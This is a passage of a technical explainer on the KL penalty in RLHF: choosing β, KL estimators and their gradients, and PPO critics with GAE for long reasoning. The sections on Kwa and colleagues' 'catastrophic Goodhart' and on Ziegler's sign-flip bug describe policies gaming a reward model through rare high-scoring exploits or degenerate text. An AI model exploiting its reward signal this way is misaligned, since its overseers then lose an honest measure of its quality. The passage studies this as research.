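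Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also say that it does not yet explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A simple case suggests one explanation. If the scores of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then reweighting them by exp(score/β) shifts the whole curve up by s²/β without changing its shape. The KL divergence is then s²/(2β²), so

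gain in average score = s²/β = s · √(2 · KL)

In this case, halving β doubles the gain in score and quadruples the divergence. This is only a rough guide, because real scores may not follow a bell curve and PPO may stop short of the optimum.

### Choosing β

The simplest approach is to fix β before training. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT. When Ouyang's team compared values using human ratings, the best were around 0.01 to 0.02, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. These numbers do not carry over directly to other systems, because the effect of β depends on the spread of the reward model's scores.

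Stiennon and colleagues trained policies from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the same reward model, and measured divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats at β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Halving β increased the divergence fivefold, somewhat more than the bell-curve estimate of four. Divergence also varied between runs with the same β. In their two main runs, both at 0.05, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy reached 18.0 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached 14.0, although the two runs also used different reward models.

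Best-of-n sampling helps to put these distances in perspective, because its divergence has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If no two responses have equal scores, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n. When a fraction u of the reference model's responses score lower than a given response, choosing the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses, which is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. For the best of n draws, E[log u] is −1/n, which gives the formula.

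Choosing the best of 8 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.2 nats, and choosing the best of 512 gives 5.2. The policy with β = 0.10 had moved about as far as best-of-128 sampling, which gives 3.9 nats. Reaching 9.4 nats would take about 33,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 19.0 would take nearly half a billion. These comparisons apply only to distance, because Stiennon and colleagues, and later Gao's team, found that PPO moves further than best-of-n sampling for similar quality.

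Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence instead and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the policy has moved too far, β rises and the penalty gets stronger. With a target of 6 nats and a measured value of 6.3, the relative error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 9 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates. The limit keeps one noisy measurement from disrupting the run, but it also slows the controller's response when the policy starts to drift quickly.

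The team set targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. With a target, the scale of the scores no longer matters much. If every score doubled, the controller would settle on a β twice as large and the optimal policy would be the same. But someone still has to decide how many nats are safe.

### What an average can hide

Trainers usually monitor the KL divergence averaged over many prompts and responses. If a policy diverges from the reference model by 100 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the rest, the average is only 0.1 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would lower the average reward by 0.005 points.

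Something similar can happen within a single prompt. Take a response that the reference model writes with a tiny probability q, and suppose the policy writes it with probability α but otherwise behaves like the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for the divergence when α is small but much larger than q:

KL ≈ α · log(α/q)

A response that appears once in a million samples from the reference model could appear once in a hundred from the trained policy, and the KL divergence could still be less than 0.1 nats. That could be a serious change for a policy that serves millions of people.

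KL divergence also measures how improbable a change is, which has little to do with how much harm it does. Adding a zero to a drug dose might raise the divergence by two or three nats if the reference model gave that token a probability of 10%. Rewriting the same answer as a harmless poem could raise it by a hundred. Ziegler and colleagues saw this difference when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was trained to produce text with the lowest possible ratings. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

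### When reward errors have heavy tails

The damage a rare response can do depends on how large the reward model's errors can get. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. This probability falls at least as fast as some exponential in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, but more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one, which makes extreme values more common.

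"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average score as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t². One response in a million then scores above 1,000, and those responses average 2,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20 points, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.08 nats. A policy that instead writes responses scoring above a million, but only once in 100,000 times, also gains about 20 points, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

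If these scores come from errors, true quality hardly changes, because almost all of the policy's responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The strategy fails when the tails are light. If the reference model's responses scored above t with probability e⁻ᵗ, a policy that scored above 1,000 just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference model. Aiming for still higher scores would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain in average score.

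Heavy tails also invalidate the formula for the optimum, because the sum Z becomes infinite for every positive β. The objective then has no best policy, since any policy can be improved on. In practice, Z is finite because a real language model has a maximum response length and therefore a finite number of possible responses. But a few rare responses with very high scores could still make up most of Z.

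The paper also proves that if the errors and true quality are both light-tailed, the errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which real reward models seem to violate, according to the paper. In the three-response example, no score is above 3, but quality still collapses because the one large error is on a poor response.

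Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One was based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the other was Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. Samples of this size are too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million responses, so the team also searched for token strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, and its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

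A policy would gain nothing from that exchange, so there is no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these two reward models. But the search may have missed better strings, and other models could behave differently. Even with heavy tails, training might not produce the policies that the theorem describes, and limiting the reward to a fixed range rules them out.

Kwa and colleagues are more worried about systems that cap the divergence or steer it toward a target, as Ziegler's controller does. Once a policy has reached that limit or target, it can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. They suggest that it would sacrifice quality in its ordinary responses to do this, though they support this claim with a simple model of the trade-off, not a proof or an experiment.

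### Why a stronger penalty did not protect InstructGPT's other skills

Ouyang and colleagues found that staying close to the reference model did not reliably preserve what that model could do. Their PPO models followed customers' instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard benchmarks. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. The final column is for PPO-ptx, a modified version of the training.

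| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about passages (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Raising β did not fully restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward on validation prompts. The team tested values as high as 2.0, 100 times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

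A likely reason is that the trainer computes the penalty only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning. These prompts were customer requests, and nearly half of those in the team's similar reward-model dataset asked for open-ended writing. A policy can stay close to the reference model on such requests while its behavior changes on reading-comprehension questions, which the penalty rarely covers.

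PPO-ptx deals with this by continuing to train the policy on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. It adds a third term to the objective:

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets the weight of this term. Unlike the KL penalty, which is computed on the policy's own responses, the new term is computed on text from a fixed source. It therefore penalizes the policy for becoming worse at predicting that text, even if the policy would never write anything similar in response to a customer. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every response sampled from the policy.

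In the table, PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance and exceeded GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long pushed its SQuADv2 and DROP scores slightly below GPT-3's again.

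Adding the extra term changed labelers' preferences little but doubled training time. It also reduced truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time, compared with 29% for PPO-ptx. The gap was smaller for the 175-billion-parameter models, at 75% and 69%. The KL penalty was still necessary with the extra term, since human ratings favored a β of 0.01 to 0.02 over zero for models trained with the pretraining mix.

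## How the KL penalty is estimated and where it enters the update

The objective contains the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, but nobody can compute this number exactly for whole responses. It is an average over everything the policy might write, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁸⁸ different responses of forty tokens. Trainers therefore estimate it from rollouts. The log ratio of a response splits into a sum over its tokens:

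log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Each term needs only the probabilities that the two models gave to one token. Averaging the sum over many rollouts gives an estimate that is unbiased, or right on average, but noisy. It can even be negative, which a true divergence never is (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*). Their alternative averages the log ratio over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token.

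### Three estimators

Most training code uses one of three cheaper formulas, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared in a short blog post. Write r for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's probability of it. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

| r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
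| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |
| 100 | −4.61 | 10.60 | 94.39 |

k1 is the plain log ratio, and it is negative whenever the reference model finds the token more likely than the policy does. k2 and k3 are never negative. k1 and k3 are unbiased, while k2 is not. k3 has the same average as k1 because the extra part, r − 1, averages zero: the average of r over the policy's tokens is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1.

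In the earlier yes/no example, where training raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, k1 and k3 both average 0.368 nats, which is the true divergence, and k2 averages 0.285 nats.

k2 and k3 can be less noisy than k1. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3, and k2's average was off by only 0.2%. With a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2's average was 25% too high. So k3 helps most when the two models are close. It is not always less noisy than k1, and in the yes/no example its standard deviation is slightly higher (0.67 against 0.66). The last row of the table suggests this is because k3 is enormous for a token that the policy has made a hundred times rarer.

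### In the reward or in the loss

An unbiased estimate is enough for plotting the divergence during training. Reducing the divergence requires its gradient, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. For any estimator k,

∇E[k] = E[ k · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇k ]

The first term arises because changing the weights changes which tokens the policy samples, and the second because it also changes the value of k for a given token.

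In the PPO pipeline, the trainer computes k as a number with no gradient through it and subtracts β·k from the *reward*. The policy gradient then multiplies this penalty by ∇log π, which gives the first term. In GRPO, the trainer adds β·k to the *loss* and differentiates it automatically. Automatic differentiation cannot go through the sampling step, so this gives only the second term.

For k1 the second term is zero, because the reference model's probabilities do not depend on the policy's weights:

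∇k1 = ∇log π − ∇log π_ref = ∇log π

E[ ∇k1 ] = E[ ∇log π ] = 0

The second line uses the same identity as the earlier argument for baselines. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model, while putting it in the reward gives the complete gradient of the KL penalty.

k2 behaves the other way round. Its derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, which is exactly what k1 contributes from the reward, so k2 has a biased value but the right gradient for a single token when it is in the loss. The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) · ∇log π, and this averages to the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Most papers call this the *forward KL*. It averages the log ratio over the reference model's text instead of the policy's.

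Suppose the policy in the yes/no example has one weight, the log odds of "yes". The table shows how much the choice matters by giving the penalty's average pull on that weight for each combination. The correct value is 0.20, and a negative value means the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
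| k3 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty's gradient has the wrong sign. The policy outputs "no" less often than the reference model does, so r is large for "no" and k3 is 2.39, compared with 0.14 for "yes". Subtracting these values from the reward penalizes "no" more heavily, which makes the policy output it even less often. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss adds their gradient terms, −0.20 and 0.40, which gives the correct gradient of 0.20.

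Tang and Munos (2025) derived these gradients in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* after finding that several open-source projects and papers differentiated an estimate of the KL divergence and assumed the result was the gradient of the divergence itself. In their simulation with 100 possible responses, putting k1 in the loss made the divergence grow over time, probably because its noise moved the weights at random.

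### Earlier tokens and later divergence

A response is a sequence, and an early token affects which later tokens the policy has the chance to write. With k1 in the reward, the gradient for the whole response is

E[ Σₜ ( k1ₜ + k1ₜ₊₁ + … + k1_T ) · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

where T is the last position. Each token is charged for its own log ratio and for all later ones. Earlier log ratios drop out for the same reason that a baseline does, since they do not depend on the token at position t. In PPO, these penalties are part of the future reward that the critic learns to predict.

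Putting k2 in the loss at every token gives instead

E[ Σₜ k1ₜ · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

This is the correct gradient of the divergence at each position if the text before that position is held fixed. It omits each token's effect on later tokens, so k2 can give an unbiased gradient for the per-token KL and still miss part of the gradient for the whole response.

For example, suppose the policy and the reference model each choose between openings A and B with equal probability. After A, the policy continues exactly as the reference model would, but after B it diverges by 2 nats. The per-token gradient for the first choice is zero because the two models agree there. The whole-response gradient makes A more likely because choosing A avoids the divergence that follows B.

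### What k3 in the loss aims for

Because k3 in the loss penalizes the forward KL, it also changes the optimum. If we treat each response as a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − score(y) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three responses scored 0, 1 and 3, the intended objective at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The forward KL gives 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, so the overrated third response gets much more weight. At β = 0.5 the difference reverses, with the third response at 0.82 instead of 0.89. The same β can therefore mean a weaker or a stronger penalty.

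Even this description is only approximate for real sequences. The forward KL of a whole response is an average over text sampled from the reference model, but the trainer computes k3 at each token given a prefix sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

The error matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty (β = 0.001), k3 in the loss and the correct per-token gradient gave similar rewards at a given divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. k3 in the loss barely reduced the intended divergence in this test. The correct per-token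 gradient did reduce it, and whole-response gradients reduced it faster.

All of this assumes that the current policy wrote the tokens, but after the first gradient step on a batch, they come from a slightly older policy, π_old. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's k3 term lacks the weight π/π_old needed to correct for this. Multiplying k3 by this weight before differentiating also restores the missing first term, so the penalty acts on the intended per-token KL. The paper's full method brought a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 52% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 41% for GRPO and 47% for DAPO, a GRPO variant. But the method also changed the clipping rule and periodically replaced the reference model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the KL correction.

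### Testing the four combinations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They used k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The reward came from checking the final answer. In place of a critic, they sampled five responses per problem and used the average reward of the other four as each response's baseline.

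| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct for the whole response | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

These results largely fit the theory. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and its stable runs performed much like training with no penalty, as expected if the term adds only noise.

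Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable combinations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training data. Using k1 in the reward gave better results on all of them than using k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average gain was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, it was 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. These gains are relative, so a gain of 19.06% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 60%.

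The cause of the gap is less certain. A larger β lowered accuracy with either combination, and the same β does not penalize equally in both, so part of the gap may arise because k3 in the loss is the stronger penalty. The Qwen policy trained with k3 in the loss did stay closer to the reference model, as measured by the forward KL, although Shah's team did not think this explained the difference. An experiment at β = 0.1 supports the bias explanation. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which corrects its gradient, beat using it in the loss alone and gave the best results of any combination on the science questions.

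Shah's team also tested *asynchronous* training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the policy. This keeps the hardware busy, but the rollouts come from older versions of the policy, so none of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with β = 0.005. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but not with the other two combinations or with no penalty. In evaluations of the Qwen2.5-7B policies, k1 in the reward again gave the more accurate model.

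The experiments did not use a learned reward model, so they don't show which combination best limits over-optimization. They also don't show that a penalty is always worthwhile, since the run with no penalty did best when the team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs.

### Why the reward placement can fail with GRPO

k1 in the reward can itself cause a collapse, depending on how the trainer turns rewards into advantages. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses are all correct and their penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After normalization, their advantages run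 from about +1.3 to −1.3, just as they would if the penalties were a hundred times larger. Shah's baseline involved no such division, which may be why the same placement worked there.

Yao and colleagues therefore normalize the original rewards first. They then add up the log ratios of each token and all later tokens, multiply the sum by β, and subtract the result from that token's advantage. This restores the whole-response KL gradient without distorting the comparison between responses. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

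| Model and test | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | Penalty added after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |

The method was clearly better with the largest model, but with the 4-billion-parameter model it did worse than the ordinary loss penalty on these tests. Yao and colleagues also describe a simpler fix from the training library verl, called k3+, which takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. The value and gradient are then both unbiased for a single token, but k3+ still omits the effect on later tokens. They report no separate accuracy gain for k3+.

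### Moving the reference model

Penalizing each token for all later divergence also adds noise, because the first token's penalty in a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens includes thousands of noisy log ratios. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, therefore argue that for long reasoning with reliable rewards the penalty should be per token and in the loss, contrary to Shah's recommendation. Their evidence is a comparison on questions that require a search engine, where WARP, which uses a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6% and GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from GRPO in more than the penalty, so this comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Shah's synchronous runs on MATH limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so the two results may apply to different response lengths.

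Zhang and Ba made two further changes to the penalty. First, they let the reference model follow the policy slowly, as an *exponential moving average* of its weights:

new reference weights = η × old reference weights + (1 − η) × policy weights

Their preferred η was 0.99, with an update every 10 training steps. The original weights' share of the reference model then halves about every 690 steps. A moving reference penalizes rapid change but lets the policy move far from its starting point over time. It needs no extra copy of the model, since the trainer already stores a reference.

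Second, they computed the KL exactly over the most likely tokens at each position, usually 32, and sampled one token from the rest of the vocabulary to estimate the remainder. For a single position, this *top-k KL* gives unbiased estimates of the KL and its gradient, and needs far less memory than a sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven sets of search questions.

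| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with k3 and a fixed reference | 31.2% |
| k3 with a moving reference | 34.8% |
| Moving reference, top-k KL in the intended direction | 36.4% |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Moving reference, top-k KL in the intended direction, plus a term that spreads probability to less likely tokens | 42.5% |

The gains on mathematics were smaller. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average over six benchmarks rose from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%.

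In the search experiment, the forward KL did better than the intended reverse KL until the extra spreading term closed the gap. The forward KL strongly discourages the policy from abandoning tokens the reference model would use, which kept the policy's choices more varied for most of training. So the direction k3 unintentionally produces can be useful, even though it does not optimize the stated objective.

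Updating the reference policy during training is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model, because the reference can move with the policy away from text on which the reward model is reliable. Zhang and Ba's experiments rewarded correct answers, so they don't test this risk.

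## The critic: predicting the outcome of an unfinished response

PPO uses the critic to turn one score for a whole response into separate credit for each token. Suppose a 500-token solution to a math problem scores 0. If the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.8 before one line and 0.1 after it, that line probably contains the mistake.

The quantity that the critic has to predict is the *value* of an unfinished response:

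V(s_t) = E[ reward still to come | s_t ]

Here s_t is the prompt plus all tokens before position t, and the average is taken over the ways the current policy might continue. The reward still to come is the final score minus the KL penalties from token t onward. Each prediction serves as the baseline for its token. Other branches of reinforcement learning also train the policy directly through the critic, but according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing methods for language models use critics only to reduce variance.

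A critic has to account for which model is writing the response, while a reward model can score a text without knowing who wrote it. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely an 8-billion-parameter model was to finish a partial solution correctly. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, and it fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the model's actual results reached 0.051. GPT-5 is better at mathematics, but it had not learned where this particular model tends to go wrong.

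### From predictions to advantages

PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages in two steps. It first computes a one-step error for each token:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The reward at token t is r_t, and γ discounts delayed rewards, though RLHF normally sets it to 1. The value after the last token is 0. If the only reward comes at the end, δ_t is the change in the prediction, except at the last token, where it is the score minus the last prediction.

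Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. To illustrate its effect, suppose a three-step solution ends in a wrong answer and scores 0, and each step counts as a single action. An accurate critic predicts 0.6 before the first step, 0.8 before the second and 0.1 before the third, so the one-step errors are +0.2, −0.7 and −0.1.

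| λ | Advantage of step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.75 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0, the good first step gets credit even though the solution failed, while at λ = 1 it gets a large negative advantage because of a later mistake. A single rollout is a poor guide at λ = 1, but over many rollouts the step's average advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, because solutions that begin with it succeed 80% of the time.

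The critic's training target comes from the same sum. The trainer adds the old prediction back to the advantage and penalizes the squared difference:

target_t = A_t + V_old(s_t)

loss = average over tokens of (V(s_t) − target_t)²

At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the target is the reward that actually followed. At λ = 0, the target is r_t + γ·V_old(s_{t+1}), so at every token except the last, the critic learns mainly from its own next prediction, which is called *bootstrapping*.

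### What λ does to bias and noise

With γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the target is a weighted average of later predictions and the real outcome. For a token with n more tokens after it,

target_t = (1 − λ)·[ V(s_{t+1}) + λ·V(s_{t+2}) + … + λⁿ⁻¹·V(s_{t+n}) ] + λⁿ·R

When λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(s_t). The critic's prediction is then an ordinary baseline, so a bad critic adds noise to the policy gradient without biasing it. When λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also uses the critic's predictions for text that already contains the token being evaluated. If the critic overrates solutions that sound confident, a confident phrase gets an undeserved positive advantage, and sampling more rollouts will not remove the error. A perfect critic would cause no bias at any λ. Lowering λ is useful because it reduces the effect of randomness in later tokens on the update.

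Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for summaries of up to 48 tokens. The weight on the real outcome, λⁿ, shrinks quickly with distance:

| λ | 40 tokens before the end | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.999888 | 99.6% | 99% | 89% | 40% |

A λ that works for summaries therefore gives the outcome almost no weight at nearly all tokens of a long reasoning trace. Venkatraman and colleagues chose the value in the last row to leave 40% of the weight on the outcome at 8,192 tokens. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, it gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, although the two values differ by only about a ten-thousandth. They point out that many earlier studies compared 1 only with much smaller values. For example, DeepSeek's comparison for long responses tried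 only 0.95 and 1.

### Where the critic starts

The reward model is a plausible starting point for the critic because it already outputs the score that the critic has to predict. However, the reward model's training loss covers only its output at the end of a finished response, not its outputs at earlier tokens.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, listed a 1-billion-parameter reward model's outputs at each token of a summary. The outputs began at −4.87, dropped as low as −7.04, and reached 0.24 just before the end-of-text token and 0.65 at that token. Every policy and reward model they examined showed the same pattern, and almost all outputs before the end were negative. If a critic started with these predictions, then at λ = 1 the second token would have an advantage of 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52 and the end-of-text token would have 0.65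 − 0.24 = 0.41, a gap unrelated to which token was better.

The critic can share a network with the policy or have its own. Ziegler's team used one network for both. Stiennon's team compared the two arrangements and found that separate networks used more memory but earned clearly more reward, measured by the reward model's score rather than human ratings. A separate critic can also be initialized from the reward model.

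The critic can also be much smaller than the policy. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, for example, had a 6-billion-parameter critic. *T1* (2026), a system for long tasks in a computer terminal, uses a critic of the same size as the policy.

### Collapse on long reasoning

These habits caused serious problems when researchers applied PPO to reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They initialized the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

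The answer checker did not score short responses higher, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages. These were systematically higher for early tokens, as expected from a critic whose predictions start low and rise toward the end. The team concluded that this bias led the policy to favor tokens typical of early positions and so to stop reasoning too soon.

They also blamed the decay of the reward signal. At λ = 0.95, the critic's target for an early token consists almost entirely of its own predictions for roughly the next 20 tokens. Those predictions can be wrong too, and information about the real outcome has to propagate back through thousands of tokens over many updates.

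Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes. Before reinforcement learning, the trainer freezes the policy and trains the critic on the policy's responses at λ = 1. During reinforcement learning, the critic's target keeps λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved on a single attempt, with an 8,000-token limit.

| Version | AIME score |
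|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with critic pretraining | 29.4 |
| PPO with critic pretraining and separate λ values (VC-PPO) | 41.9 |

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO scored 38.9. More critic pretraining did not always help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The team attributed the drop between 100 and 150 steps to overfitting.

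The middle row of the table probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. When the team varied the policy's λ and kept the critic's at 1, the scores were 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The last score equals the one in the middle row, and the two runs also match on a science benchmark. If the middle row did use λ = 1 for both, it shows that noisy advantages hurt the policy, but not that a λ of 0.95 hurts the critic.

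*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on that point. It uses the same base model, adds further changes, and then removes them one at a time. The scores are for AIME 2024.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Three runs of the full VAPO method all peaked at 60 or 61 points. Four of VAPO's seven changes do not concern the critic, and removing any one of those lowered the score by 5 to 14 points, whereas removing critic pretraining lowered it by 49.

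Length-adaptive λ sets the policy's λ according to the number of tokens l in the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05·l)

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000. GAE's lookahead is then about 5% of the response, whatever its length. The real outcome still has almost no direct effect on the early tokens, since its weight at the first token is only about e⁻²⁰, or two parts in a billion. Those tokens depend on the critic's predictions, which may be why pretraining mattered so much.

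*T1* also trains its critic before the policy takes any step, and monitors it by *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (outcome − prediction) / variance of outcome

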